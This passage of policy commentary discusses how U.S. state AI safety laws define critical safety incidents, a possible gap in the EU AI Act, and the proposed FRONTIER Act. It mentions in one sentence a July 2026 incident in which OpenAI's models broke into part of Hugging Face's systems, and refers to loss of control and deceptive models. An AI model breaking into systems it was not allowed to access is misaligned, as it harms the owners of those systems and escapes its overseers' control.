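Weak laws could also lead to stronger ones by revealing dangerous behaviour, but this depends on what developers have to report. Under the three state laws, a loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The definition also covers some deceptive models and catastrophic damage, but it might well not have covered the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. The EU's law may have a similar gap, because the text in AGORA's *EU AI Act*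 (2024) exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market.

*The FRONTIER Act*, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the states' definition but drops the condition that someone must die or be injured. If Congress passed it, state laws would have served as the basis for a broader national one.

Passing a strict law doesn't guarantee strict rules either. The EU passed the most demanding of these laws in 2024, and all of it was due to apply by August 2027, but the last of the high-risk rules will now start a year later.
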